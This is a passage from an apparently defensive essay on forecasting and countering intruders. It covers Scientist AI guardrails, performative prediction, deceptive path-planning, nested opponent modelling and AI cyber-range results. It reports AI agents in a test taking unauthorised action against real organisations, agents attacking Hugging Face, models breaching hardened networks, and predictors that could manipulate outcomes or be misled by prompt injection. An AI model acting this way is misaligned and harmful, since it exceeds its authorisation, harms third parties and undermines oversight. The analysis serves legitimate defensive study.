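The argument also depends on the posterior itself being safe behind the guardrail, and checking each answer separately doesn't ensure this. Suppose ten answers each raise the log-odds of theft by 0.4. Each passes a threshold of 0.5, but if their effects add up, the probability of theft rises from 2 per cent to about 53 per cent.

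With unlimited computing power, the predictor would match the posterior, so developers wouldn't need the bound, but they would still need the posterior to be safe. The theorem uses the posterior to measure harm, so if the posterior misses a hazard, an unsafe predictor can count as safe.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Performative prediction happens when a forecast changes the outcome it describes. In Hudson's example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it.

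| Forecast | Extra care | Actual risk | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Yes | 20% | 70 points |
| 71% | Yes | 20% | 51 points |
| 70% | No | 90% | 20 points |
| 20% | No | 90% | 70 points |

No forecast is correct once the hospital has acted on it. A predictor fully optimised for accuracy will forecast 70 per cent, which leaves these patients without the care they need. A forecast of payroll theft could have the same problem if staff disconnect the server only above a certain probability.

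Bengio and colleagues (2025) suggested that the system could predict what would happen if it didn't exist or had no effect on the world. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that this describes the wrong world, because the person asking will read the answer. Such an answer may still help a defender, since it describes what the intruder will probably do if left alone.

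The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues treats each released prediction as an intervention, which means an action from outside that sets the answer to a particular value. The predictor estimates what would happen after each possible answer, and no training signal runs back to it through the answer's effects. In the hospital, it would estimate a 20 per cent risk after any answer above 70 per cent, and a 90 per cent risk otherwise. The scaffold then looks for a self-consistent answer, q, that would still be right after its release:

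q = P(event | the scaffold releases q).

The hospital case has no consistent answer. For such cases, the paper suggests that the scaffold could release the answer that comes closest to being consistent. Here that is 70 per cent, the same harmful answer that a predictor optimised for accuracy would give. The guardrail might withhold it, and people could at least see the scaffold's rule and change it. A better option would be to release both estimates, 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it, and let the doctors decide.

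Hudson shows that asking for both estimates can fail if the predictor is scored on the actual outcome. It could give a false estimate that extra care would raise the risk above 90 per cent. The hospital would then withhold the care, so nobody would test that estimate, and the predictor would score well because a 90 per cent risk is easier to predict than a 20 per cent risk.

His remedy is to have two or more predictors compete, scoring each on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. Making the outcome more predictable helps them all equally, so none gains by steering it. In a toy environment, training this way improved accuracy and could remove manipulation that a predictor had already learned. Consequence-invariant training instead removes the incentive by never rewarding a predictor for the outcomes its answers cause.

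But even an honest predictor may be wrong about what would happen after an answer that nobody has released. If it always tells the hospital "90 per cent", the hospital's records don't show what would have happened after "20 per cent". Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such counterfactuals accurately is an open problem. The formal paper suggests including toy examples of forecasts that affect their own outcomes in the training data.

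### Several answers that would all come true

Some questions have more than one self-consistent answer. Heitzig describes a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. An answer of 0.1 would turn out to be accurate, and so would 0.8 or 0.9, because the answer affects how much money the investors put in and how hard everyone works. The system can't choose between these answers on accuracy alone, so when it picks one, it is making a decision about the founder's future.

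Bengio and colleagues leave this choice to the scaffold, which must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. For example, the scaffold could choose the answer with the lowest predicted harm. Heitzig proposes reporting a set of probabilities instead. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if readers adopted any part of it and acted on it. Several sets may meet this condition, so the system reports the smallest one, which the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees exists.

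A program can build the set step by step. It starts with what would happen if the system refused to answer, adds what would happen if readers acted on that prediction, and continues from there. In Heitzig's example, the start-up has a 0.4 chance of success if the system gives no answer. Announcing 0.4 would discourage people and lower the chance to about 0.31, and further steps lead down towards 0.1. The smallest set covers 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some scattered values up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9 because the process never reaches them.

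Another version of the rule includes every single answer that would come true, and gives the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90. Heitzig leaves open which version is better, so developers still have to choose, but they do so before anyone asks about a particular start-up or attack. The wider range wouldn't help an analyst much, but a guardrail could check the highest probability of harm in the set and pass uncertain cases to a person.

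### Criticism and experiments

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the formal paper, describes it as a case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. In April 2026, a few months before the paper came out, the podcast host Robert Wiblin told Bengio that critics doubted the approach would be as technically solid in practice. They also thought it might arrive too late, because leading AI systems were advancing quickly and were expensive to match.

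Bengio replied that there was no guarantee of success, but that the stakes justified trying several approaches. Wiblin also doubted Bengio's claim that Scientist AI might be more capable than current systems, because if it were, companies would have a strong reason to invest in it. Bengio said that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition kept companies focused on small changes to their existing methods. LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a system on the scale of the leading models would cost billions.

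The formal paper proposes experiments but reports none. Researchers could test whether the predictor distinguishes "X is true" from "someone claimed X", and whether its answers stay the same when they paraphrase or translate a question. They could also search for dangerous predictors with similar training losses.

A cheaper experiment would start from an existing language model and train it further on contextualised data. Bengio and colleagues say that this could provide evidence about safety and accuracy, but their actual design doesn't start from one. Their argument for a small R_shell relies on a random starting point, so it wouldn't directly apply to a model that had already learned to imitate people.

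### Using the predictor against an intruder

The bound covers only part of what a defender needs. It applies to harms that require many coordinated errors or very large ones, but a payroll theft may need only one modest mistake, such as accepting the false tester's message. The paper doesn't cover honest mistakes. It also leaves open whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards, which is a particular problem for attacks missing from the data.

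According to the paper's accuracy argument, the predictor's estimate will approach the posterior, given enough computing power. But the posterior may be wrong about an intruder's motive, because nobody can observe the motive directly and the intruder's behaviour may not be enough to determine it. When asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio said that the meanings of unobserved statements might drift during training. He had arguments that this wouldn't happen but couldn't rule it out.

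Misuse is outside the paper's scope too. A thief could ask an honest predictor which route into the payroll database the staff would be least likely to notice. For a public version, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest refusing all questions about the behaviour of agents. Such refusals would also stop defenders from asking what an intruder wants, so they would need a less restricted version and have to keep it secure.

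The predictor doesn't seek evidence either. Fornasiere and colleagues say that if two theories fit the data equally well, it averages across them and has no drive to run an experiment that would separate them. An analyst or the scaffold would have to investigate. Bengio told Wiblin that developers could build an agent by asking the predictor how likely each action is to achieve a user's goal and a safety goal. That system would be goal-directed, though its predictor would not. Bengio believes that similar guarantees are possible for such an agent, but the formal paper doesn't cover this case.

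Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, is also excluded. Contextualisation should help, because it records "please ignore the alerts" as somebody's request rather than as an instruction. But Bengio and colleagues describe what contextualisation must achieve and don't provide a finished program that does it. If the program wrongly recorded "the sender is a security tester" as a fact, the predictor would base its predictions on the thief's lie.

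The argument also requires training data that no adversary has curated, but intruders create many of the records a defender learns from. When an audience member raised this problem at Bengio's 2025 talk, he replied that the system would label doubtful statements as claims and record their source. Such labelling is a better defence against false statements than against misleading facts. The copied header in Olympic Destroyer really did match Lazarus's malware, so a program could correctly record the match as a fact. Labelling claims therefore wouldn't protect the predictor from undetected false flags.

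## What changes when the attacker tries to mislead the defender?

An attacker who knows that the defender is trying to infer their goal can choose actions partly to influence what the defender concludes. Hiding actions or planting a false flag leaves the defender with missing or misleading evidence. In goal obfuscation, the attacker chooses actions that fit several goals, so the defender can reason correctly from true evidence and still learn little about the attacker's goal.

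*Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) measures obfuscation by counting the candidate goals that still fit everything the observer has seen. In its example, a truck has to deliver two of four packages, so there are six possible pairs. Two of the packages are at factory A and two are at factory B. An enemy sees the truck loading but can't tell the packages apart, while a friend with a barcode database can tell which factory each package came from. If the truck takes both packages from A, the friend knows which pair it is delivering, but the enemy still has six candidates.

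The truck's driver must know what each observer can see to plan this, as Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge. A defender can therefore gain a lot from a sensor the intruder doesn't know about, and using one requires only prediction.

### The price of an ambiguous route

Suppose an intruder is crossing an open floor divided into squares. A payroll safe and a backup store are both ten rows ahead, the safe five columns to the left and the store five columns to the right. A straight step has length 1 and a diagonal step has length √2. The intruder wants the safe. The shortest route to it takes five diagonal steps and five straight ones, in any order, and is about 12.07 long.

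A recogniser that compares costs, like Ramírez and Geffner's, gives the two targets equal probability while the intruder stays in the middle column.

| Route to the safe | Length | Distance left once the safe looks likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal steps first, then straight | 12.07 | 12.07 |
| Five steps straight, then diagonal | 12.07 | 7.07 |
| Ten steps straight, then five left | 15 | 5 |
| To the store, then ten steps left | 22.07 | 5 |

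The intruder can hide the target for five steps without lengthening the route by leaving the diagonal steps until last. Hiding it for ten steps makes the route 24 per cent longer, but this may help the intruder if the guards are slow. Suppose the guards need as long to reach the safe as the intruder needs to cover a distance of 6. They will arrive in time if they learn the target after five steps, when the intruder has 7.07 left to go, but too late if they learn it after ten, when the intruder has 5 left.

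Masters and Sardina, in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, give a formula for how close to the real target an intruder can get before a recogniser of this kind must favour it:

β = (c + a − b)/2.

Here a is the distance from the start to the real target, b the distance from the start to the decoy, and c the distance between the targets. In the example, β = (10 + 12.07 − 12.07)/2 = 5, so no route can do better than the last two in the table.

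Masters and Sardina assume a naive observer who doesn't expect deception. A more suspicious observer would notice that an intruder who takes a sixth straight step is no longer on a shortest route to either target and is probably hiding something, but it still couldn't tell which target the intruder wants. Suspicion helps more against the route that goes to the store first, because an intruder who reaches the store and keeps walking clearly doesn't want it. Masters and Sardina's observer misses this clue because its estimate depends only on where the intruder is now. A better predictive model would use the clue, but the middle column would still be ambiguous.

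They tested their routes on 50 problems from video-game maps, each with three decoys. The shortest routes overall had an average length of 215.9. The shortest routes that hid the real goal up to the limit averaged 248.7, or 15 per cent more, while routes that went to a decoy first averaged 375.2. Halfway to the limit, 40 per cent of the shortest routes overall also hadn't revealed the real goal, although they weren't designed to deceive.

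A defender can also change the layout. Suppose the company builds a wall along the middle column, from the third row to the far side of the room. The distance between the safe and the store rises to about 20, so β rises to about 10, and the intruder can stay ambiguous for only two steps. People choose where to put the wall for its effect on intruders, but the recogniser only needs an updated map. But Masters and Sardina point out that such changes can let a deceiver start a convincing feint earlier.

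### An observer that learns

A real defender may see the same attacker many times. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, studied deception when both sides can learn from earlier encounters. An agent crossed a grid of 49 by 49 or 100 by 100 squares towards one of five candidate goals, 400 times in a row. The observer was a small neural network trained on honest shortest routes. On each crossing, it received the first 40 to 60 per cent of the route and gave every goal a probability. It then received the full route and the true goal, and adjusted its weights. The agent received the observer's probabilities. Cao and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times.

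One of the agents used a fixed method from *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), which runs cost-based goal recognition in reverse to find ambiguous actions. It did well at first because the observer had never seen a deceptive route. But it kept taking much the same path, and the observer gradually learned to infer its goal from that path. Another agent adjusted its behaviour after every crossing. Its goal also became easier to infer, because it was always responding to an outdated version of the observer.

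Cao and colleagues' own method, Deceptive Meta Planning, adds a slower kind of learning. After every two crossings, it uses feedback from both to change the starting point for the agent's later adjustments, accounting for how the observer tends to learn. This agent kept changing its routes, which were slightly longer than the other agents' routes. Throughout the 400 crossings, the observer assigned a lower probability to this agent's true goal than to any other agent's.

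The researchers then added pirates, who took the shortest path towards whichever goal the observer thought most likely. The tests used agents and observers that had already met 50, 200 or 400 times. The pirates caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience, though the rate rose most slowly for Deceptive Meta Planning, the best deceiver.

This observer only makes predictions. Its forecasts influence the agent's next route, so this is a case of performative prediction, but its training rewards only the probability it gave to the true goal. This training was enough to gradually weaken a fixed deception and to make an adaptive one less effective against the pirates.

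Both sides had information they would often lack in practice. Defenders don't always find out what an intruder wanted, and intruders rarely see the defender's probabilities. Keeping those probabilities secret can make it harder for an intruder to adapt. The paper also leaves unclear whether the true goal changed between crossings. If it stayed the same, the observer could have improved partly by learning which goal to expect.

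### Each side models the other

Deceptive Meta Planning works by anticipating how the observer will learn. The observer could anticipate that in turn, and so on without end.

In a simple game, a guard can watch either the payroll safe or the backup store, and an intruder can attack either one. If the intruder attacks the unwatched target, the company loses 3 for the payroll or 1 for the backups. A simple intruder goes for the payroll, so the guard watches the payroll. An intruder who expects this attacks the backups. A guard who expects that watches the backups, which leaves the payroll unwatched again.

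One solution is to stop the reasoning at a fixed depth. *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) describes a method in which an agent at level k assumes that its opponent reasons at some lower level and assigns a probability to each of those levels. If the guard thinks that 70 per cent of intruders are simple and 30 per cent expect a watch on the payroll, it forecasts a 70 per cent chance of an attack on the payroll. Watching the payroll then has an expected loss of 0.3, compared with 2.1 for watching the backups.

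To make this forecast, the program has to work out the best move for each kind of intruder and for the guard that the cleverer intruder imagines. A purely predictive system could report "70 per cent" without choosing anything for the real guard. When both sides can see the whole state of the game, the number of planning problems grows only in proportion to the number of levels.

Usually each side also has private information. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a standard model of an agent that must act without seeing everything relevant. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first appeared in 2005) extends it to an *interactive* POMDP by treating the other agent's beliefs and preferences as part of what is hidden. Beliefs are then nested in levels. A level-0 agent treats everybody else's actions as noise, a level-1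 agent has beliefs about the world and about level-0 opponents, and so on upwards.

In their example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. A player can open a door or listen for a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85 per cent of the time. Two growls from the left make it 97 per cent likely that the tiger is on the left. But whenever a player opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side. If the other player opened a door between the two growls, the first growl is worthless and the probability is only 85 per cent. A player gains 10 points for finding the prize, loses 100 for meeting the tiger and loses 1 for listening, so with one move left, a player should open a door only when at least 90 per cent sure. Each player therefore needs to estimate what the other has done, which depends on what the other has heard.

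Updating these beliefs requires a lot of planning, because for every model of the opponent, the program has to compute what that opponent would do, what they would then observe and how their beliefs would change. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi estimate that this requires solving roughly Mˡ ordinary POMDPs for l levels with M models at each level, or about a thousand for three levels with ten models each. *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) reduces the work at run time by training networks to estimate the beliefs at each level.

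Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi separate predicting the other agent's actions from choosing one's own. A defender can update its beliefs about the attacker without choosing an action. The program still computes plans, including plans for an imagined defender, but it outputs an estimate of what the attacker will do.

Deeper reasoning doesn't fully solve the problem, because an opponent who reasons one level further may still be unpredictable. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) describes how an agent can exploit an opponent that reasons less deeply by anticipating how that opponent's beliefs will change, and proposes anomaly detection as a defence. The defender can't reason through unlimited levels either. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi explain that a perfectly optimal agent would have to model its opponent's model of itself, which leads to an impossibility result much like Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

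Game theorists usually avoid the regress by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. In the guard's game, the guard should watch the payroll with probability 3/4 and the backups otherwise. The expected loss is then the same for an attack on the payroll (3 × 1/4 = 0.75) as for an attack on the backups (1 × 3/4 = 0.75), so the intruder gains nothing by guessing the guard's reasoning. In equilibrium, the intruder attacks the payroll a quarter of the time.

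Finding an equilibrium means optimising for both sides together. A program could still do this as a calculation and report only the forecast, a 25 per cent chance of an attack on the payroll. But that forecast depends on the guard playing the equilibrium strategy too, so the program also needs the defender's actual strategy as an input. If the manager always has the guard watch the payroll, and the intruder knows it, the chance of an attack there falls to zero.

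Equilibrium strategies can also leave information about a particular opponent unused. Against an intruder who always targets the payroll, a guard playing the equilibrium strategy loses 0.75 on average, while a guard who correctly predicts this loses nothing. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi make a similar criticism, and add that a game may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them.

### Choosing where to look

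So far, the defender's estimates have depended on whatever evidence arrived. In active goal recognition, the defender chooses what to observe, as an analyst does when deciding which server to monitor. *Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) studies an observer who also has other work to do.

In one simulation, a person walks along a corridor towards one of 21 doors, which only the observer can open. At each step the observer can work for a reward of 10, look at the person for a penalty of 2, or open a door. Opening the right door when the person has reached it earns 100, and a mistake brings a penalty of 100. In another simulation, the observer moves around a map and sees the person only when the person is in view. The table shows average rewards over 1,000 runs.

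| Strategy | Corridor | Map |
|---|---|---|
| Only do the other work | 157.1 | 72.5 |
| Only recognise the goal and help | 68.1 | 53.3 |
| Balance the two | 205.3 | 102.8 |
| Balance the two, with free observations | 223.1 | 104.6 |

In the corridor, the best strategy was to work for the first few steps, when looking would reveal little, and then look every so often. On the map, choosing when to look worked nearly as well as seeing the person all the time. These problems were small, and the solver could not handle versions with more than about 6,000 states.

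The person in these simulations wasn't trying to hide anything. Checking the position of the intruder in the middle column more often wouldn't help until the intruder turned. The defender would have to look for something that differs between the two goals, as the barcodes did in the truck example. A camera that could show whether the intruder was carrying safe-cracking tools might reveal the intruder's goal on the first step.

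### Blocking several goals at once

A defender may not need to know the attacker's goal. *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that looks for landmarks shared by all the likely goals and tries to make one of them impossible to reach. In the company's network, payroll theft and extortion might both require a valid login and administrator rights, so resetting the stolen password could stop either crime. This works well against obfuscation, because an intruder who takes only steps that serve both goals relies on steps that a single block could remove.

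The paper's main example is a police patrol trying to stop a terrorist who may leave a city by bus, train or plane. At every step, the program does the following.

1. It uses Ramírez and Geffner's probabilistic method to find the most likely goals.
2. It looks for landmarks shared by all of those goals that the police can block in time.
3. If it finds one, it plans how to block it.
4. Otherwise, it moves the patrol towards a central position, giving more weight to landmarks that several goals share.

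In one case, no single block would cover all three exits, so the patrol moves one square towards the centre. The terrorist's first move then makes the airport an unlikely target, and the police can close a square that the routes to the bus and train stations share. If the patrol had waited to see that first move, it would have been too late to close the square.

Pozanco and colleagues compared this approach with three others on 100 random problems in each of four domains. The table shows the approximate share of opponents each approach stopped.

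| Domain | Wait until a block is possible | Move at random first | Head for a random goal first | Move to the centre first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | 30% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Painting blocks | 30% | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Mars rovers | 70% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| Hiring | 70% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

Moving early helped in every domain, although in the rover game heading for a random goal worked as well as heading for the centre. The opponents were easy to predict because each had a goal from the program's list, followed an optimal plan in full view and never reacted to being blocked. An opponent who knew the patrol's rule could make a false start to draw it away from the real exit. Pozanco and colleagues acknowledge that moving to the centre sometimes makes an opponent impossible to stop.

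### Can the choice sit in a separate component?

The police program begins choosing outputs for their effects at step 3, or at step 4 if no block is available. Before then, it estimates which exit the terrorist wants and works out what each escape would require. In Amato and Baisero's corridor, the observer begins choosing this way when it decides whether to use a step to look, before it has touched any door.

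Engineers can put that choice in a separate component, the chooser. The predictor estimates what the attacker would probably do in response to each action the defender might take, and the chooser compares those predictions. In the guard's game, the chooser might compare predictions for three schedules, under the assumption that the intruder will learn which one is in use.

| Schedule | Predicted attack | Expected loss |
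|---|---|---|
| Always watch the payroll | Backups | 1 |
| Always watch the backups | Payroll | 3 |
| Watch the payroll three quarters of the time, at random | Either | 0.75 |

The chooser, which picks the random schedule, is goal-directed, but it can be a short piece of code that selects from a list people have approved, and an analyst can check its choice before it takes effect. Nothing in the predictor favors one schedule over another. The same division works for observation if the predictor estimates what each possible observation would show under each goal and the chooser decides whether that information is worth obtaining.

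Pozanco and colleagues' program is close to this design. It uses an existing goal recogniser, passes the result to a separate planner and limits each round to 600 seconds. An attack on a computer network may leave an analyst no time to approve each response, but people could approve a few reversible ones in advance, such as suspending an account for ten minutes.

The separation between the predictor and the chooser can fail if engineers train them together to block as many attacks as possible, because training could then favour exaggerated forecasts, as in the earlier example of the alerting program. Engineers can avoid this by scoring the predictor only on its accuracy on recorded attacks and testing the chooser separately.

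Deceiving the attacker raises a similar problem. If intruders can see the defender's forecasts, as Cao and colleagues' agent could, the defender has a reason to publish false ones. It is safer to keep the forecasts private and let the chooser decide whether to set up a decoy. The predictor can then give an honest estimate of whether the decoy will work.

A short list of responses keeps the chooser bounded, but it also gives the attacker something to plan around.

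## Does anticipating new kinds of attack require open-ended planning?

Each method so far relies on some kind of list, whether of goals, actions, past attacks or approved responses. An open-ended attacker, who can try anything, has every reason to look for what the list leaves out. This suggests an argument that a purely predictive defender must eventually lose:

1. The defender can recognise an attack only if the hypothesis set includes it.
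2. An open-ended attacker will eventually do something outside any fixed set.
3. New hypotheses come only from searching for attacks that would work.
4. A defender who searches less widely than the attacker will miss some of the attacks that the attacker finds.

If all four claims are true, the defender has to search as widely as the attacker, which seems to require the kind of open-ended planner the defender hoped to avoid.

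The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has produced good evidence that such attackers are possible. It tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. The steps form nine milestones on the way to copying data from a protected database (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). In AISI's results from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). By May, a newer version of the model was finishing in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

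AISI planted the route through The Last Ones, so the range's designers could have listed the attack in advance. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range, Zero Energy, where they couldn't have done this because there was no planted route. Zero Energy also has stronger protection, but two OpenAI models found ways through it. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

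The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Even the people who knew it best, then, hadn't foreseen every way to break into it.

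The test favoured the attacker because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was responding to alerts, and a setup error started the models further inside the network than AISI intended. The results are still evidence that a model can find routes nobody had listed. However, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, cautioned that they were not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

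### New methods and new goals

An attack can use a new method to reach a familiar goal. In Zero Energy, the models found their own routes, but they were trying to control the computers in a company's research division, a goal any defender would have listed. A hypothesis set can cover new methods if it describes attacks by the harm they do, such as "the payroll records leave the company", instead of by their steps.

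The recogniser then has to handle routes that aren't in its model. When the thief in the earlier payroll example used an unknown flaw, the planner-based method came to rate extortion as more likely, while theft still had the highest landmark score.

Goals can be unexpected too. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been looking for information about a scoring program, and few companies would have listed that as a reason for a break-in. The defender can allow for such cases by adding "something else" to the list of possible goals. Suppose theft has a prior probability of 0.60, extortion 0.35 and something else 0.05. The intruder then does something that has a probability of 0.001 if the goal is theft or extortion and, by the defender's estimate, 0.02 if it is something else. The probability of something else rises to about 0.51.

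That is a good reason to call an analyst, but the defender still doesn't know what the intruder wants or will do next. The figure of 0.02 is also a guess, because nobody can calculate how likely an action is under a goal that nobody has described.

### Where new hypotheses come from

Defenders also get new hypotheses from attacks that have already happened. Other victims publish reports, and an intruder's actions can reveal the method. If a thief reads the payroll database through an unknown flaw, the log may show somebody reading records without the usual login. The defender can then add that action to the model without having had to think of it themselves.

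This does little to help the first victim if the thief has already gone. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that records of what people have done are likely to have large gaps, because experts avoid the worst mistakes and most data comes from routine situations. A model that learns only from such data may fail badly in unusual situations.

One of Gwern's examples is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first learned to predict moves from human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It then became much better than any human by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that never appeared in the human games. A predictor that learns only from past break-ins could similarly miss attacks that never appeared in them.

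A defender therefore needs some kind of search to learn about an attack before anybody has used it, but may not need one if it is acceptable to learn about the attack while it is happening.

### Anticipating an attack and recognising one

Suppose an attack has eight steps, with ten options at each. A defender who wanted to foresee every attack would have to consider 10⁸, or 100 million, possible sequences. Once the defender has seen the intruder choose the first five steps, only 10³, or 1,000, continuations remain.

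Watching an attack also makes an incomplete list less of a problem. Suppose each step has 12 options and the defender knows 10. The known options cover (10/12)⁸, or 23 per cent, of complete eight-step attacks, but (10/12)³, or 58 per cent, of the ways an attack could continue after five steps.

This advantage can disappear if the early steps look harmless. If the intruder's five steps are among 1,000 ordinary-looking events, there are about 8 trillion possible sets of five, far more than the 100 million attacks the defender was trying not to search. A real system wouldn't check every combination, but it needs some way to tell which events belong together. Qin and Lee's system did this with a library of known plans, which wouldn't contain a new attack.

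Early steps also don't help in recognising an attack in time if the last one does all the damage and nothing before it is suspicious. An employee who runs the payroll may read the records every week for years, then send them to a competitor. Reading the records is part of the job, so there is no sign of the theft until it is too late to prevent it.

Many attacks give the defender more time than this. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. But the models spent part of that time doing research and building tools, and a real attacker might be able to do that work beforehand on a copy of the same software.

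Long attacks also give the defender more chances to notice something. If a monitor had a 10 per cent chance of noticing each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, independently of the others, it would notice at least one step in 97 per cent of completed attacks. With a 2 per cent chance per step, it would do so in 48 per cent. We can't tell from the test which figure is more realistic, because the range had no active defenders and the models were not penalised for setting off alerts. The chances probably aren't independent either, since an attacker who can hide one step can often hide the next.

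### Defences that don't need the attacker's intent

A defender can sometimes stop an attack without knowing its purpose. One way is anomaly detection, which flags departures from normal behaviour. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents in a cyber test had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The team could tell that something was wrong without knowing the agents' purpose, but by then the agents had already acted.

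The main drawback is false alarms. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka found a false-alarm rate of about 2.4 per cent for ordinary walking paths. At that rate, a system that checked 10,000 harmless logins a day would raise about 240 false alarms. Even if it also caught one real intruder every day, more than 99 per cent of its alarms would be false. In *Planning to Discover and Counteract Attacks* (2010), Kichkaylo, Ryutov and colleagues suggest using a diagnostic action to check whether an alarm is real, though they warn that such actions can disrupt legitimate work.

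Language models might help by reading the logs, but the little evidence available isn't very encouraging. Security Today (2026) reports on a benchmark in which the security company Simbian asked 11 models to find attacks in realistic records. None passed, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, found an average of 46 per cent of the evidence for each type of tactic. It could still detect more than half of all attacks, because one piece of evidence may be enough to start an investigation. Simbian designed the benchmark itself, and stronger models have come out since it published the results in April.

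Another approach is to guard the few states that every harmful plan must reach. To steal payroll records, for example, a thief has to get them out of the company, so a strict limit on data leaving the payroll server could stop thefts by methods nobody had anticipated. The defender has to know what needs protecting but doesn't have to predict how an attacker would reach it.

This works best when the attack, by definition, requires reaching the state. For example, stealing records always involves getting hold of them, whatever the method. Administrator rights, as in the earlier landmark example, may be necessary only in the defender's model. But states that are necessary by definition tend to come late in an attack, when the defender has little time to respond.

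Guarding a state doesn't make it unreachable, either. In Zero Energy, the models had to obtain one particular administrator's credentials, and both Astra models did so in every completed run. (AISI had turned off some of the protections built into Windows because they didn't work well in the simulation.)

Much of Haigh's advice after the test doesn't depend on the intruder's intent. He recommended taking systems off the internet if they don't need to be on it, protecting administrator accounts, preparing to isolate compromised machines and keeping tested backups. Backups limit the damage from encrypted disks whether the intruder is an extortionist, a vandal or somebody with a motive nobody has thought of. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

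### Proving that a list of attacks is complete

A defender who relies on a list of attack rules could try to prove that the list is complete. Dax and Künnemann (2021) did this in *On the Soundness of Infrastructure Adversaries* for a model of large-scale attacks on email. Earlier researchers had used the model to compare ways of protecting users from eavesdropping by foreign countries.

Those researchers used Stackelberg planning, in which the defender acts first and the attacker then picks the most damaging attack still available. The program discards a set of defences if another set is at least as good on both cost and worst-case loss and better on at least one of them. Suppose the company from the payroll example can put the payroll on a separate network, keep tested backups, or do both.

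| Defence | Cost | Loss from theft | Loss from extortion | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Separate network | 20 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Tested backups | 10 | 80 | 15 | 80 |
| Both | 30 | 10 | 15 | 15 |

The program rejects using the separate network alone, because an attacker could switch to extortion. It keeps the other three rows and leaves people to decide how much to spend. Nobody has to estimate which crime the attacker prefers. But if the company has overlooked an attack that also destroys the backups, the worst loss of 15 in the last row is wrong.

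The email model has 16 rules for attackers. Each rule gives the conditions, such as control of certain parts of the network, under which an attacker can compromise something else. Dax and Künnemann compared these rules with a much more detailed model of the messages that mail servers and address-lookup services exchange. The rules are *sound* if they can reproduce every attack possible in the detailed model.

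To prove this, they checked that each kind of compromise occurs in the detailed model only when the conditions for some matching rule have been met. If this is true for every kind, the rules can rebuild any attack one compromise at a time.

The work exposed two flaws in the rules. They treated control of a server's numerical address as control of its domain name, but not the other way round. They also counted part of the address lookup as protected by a security check that machines usually don't perform there. After Dax and Künnemann corrected both flaws, a standard verification program proved the remaining conditions in about ten seconds. The result applies to networks of any size or layout built from the same protocols.

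This is a real alternative to foreseeing every attack, because the program didn't have to list them all to show that none was missing. But the proof covers only attacks possible in the detailed model, which assumes perfect cryptography and leaves out TLS, a widely used protocol for encrypting connections. It doesn't cover ordinary software bugs or employees who give away their passwords. The models that solved Zero Energy drew on the inner workings of the operating system as well as protocols and cryptography, so a proof like this would probably have covered only part of what they did.

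Dax and Künnemann also couldn't prove that every attack in the rules is possible, because existing verification programs can't check the property this requires. A model that includes impossible attacks could lead a defender to spend money on the wrong protections. The two researchers put uncertainty about the attacker's intentions outside the scope of formal analysis, so a defender who wants to know what an intruder wants needs another method.

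### A search that ends in a report

A search for new attacks can be limited and can end with a report instead of an action. Kichkaylo and colleagues built a prototype of this kind for IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Analysts enter several goals, some hostile and some innocent, along with fragments of plans. A planner combines the fragments into complete plans and shows them the results. As with the planner-based recogniser, the goals are only hypothetical.

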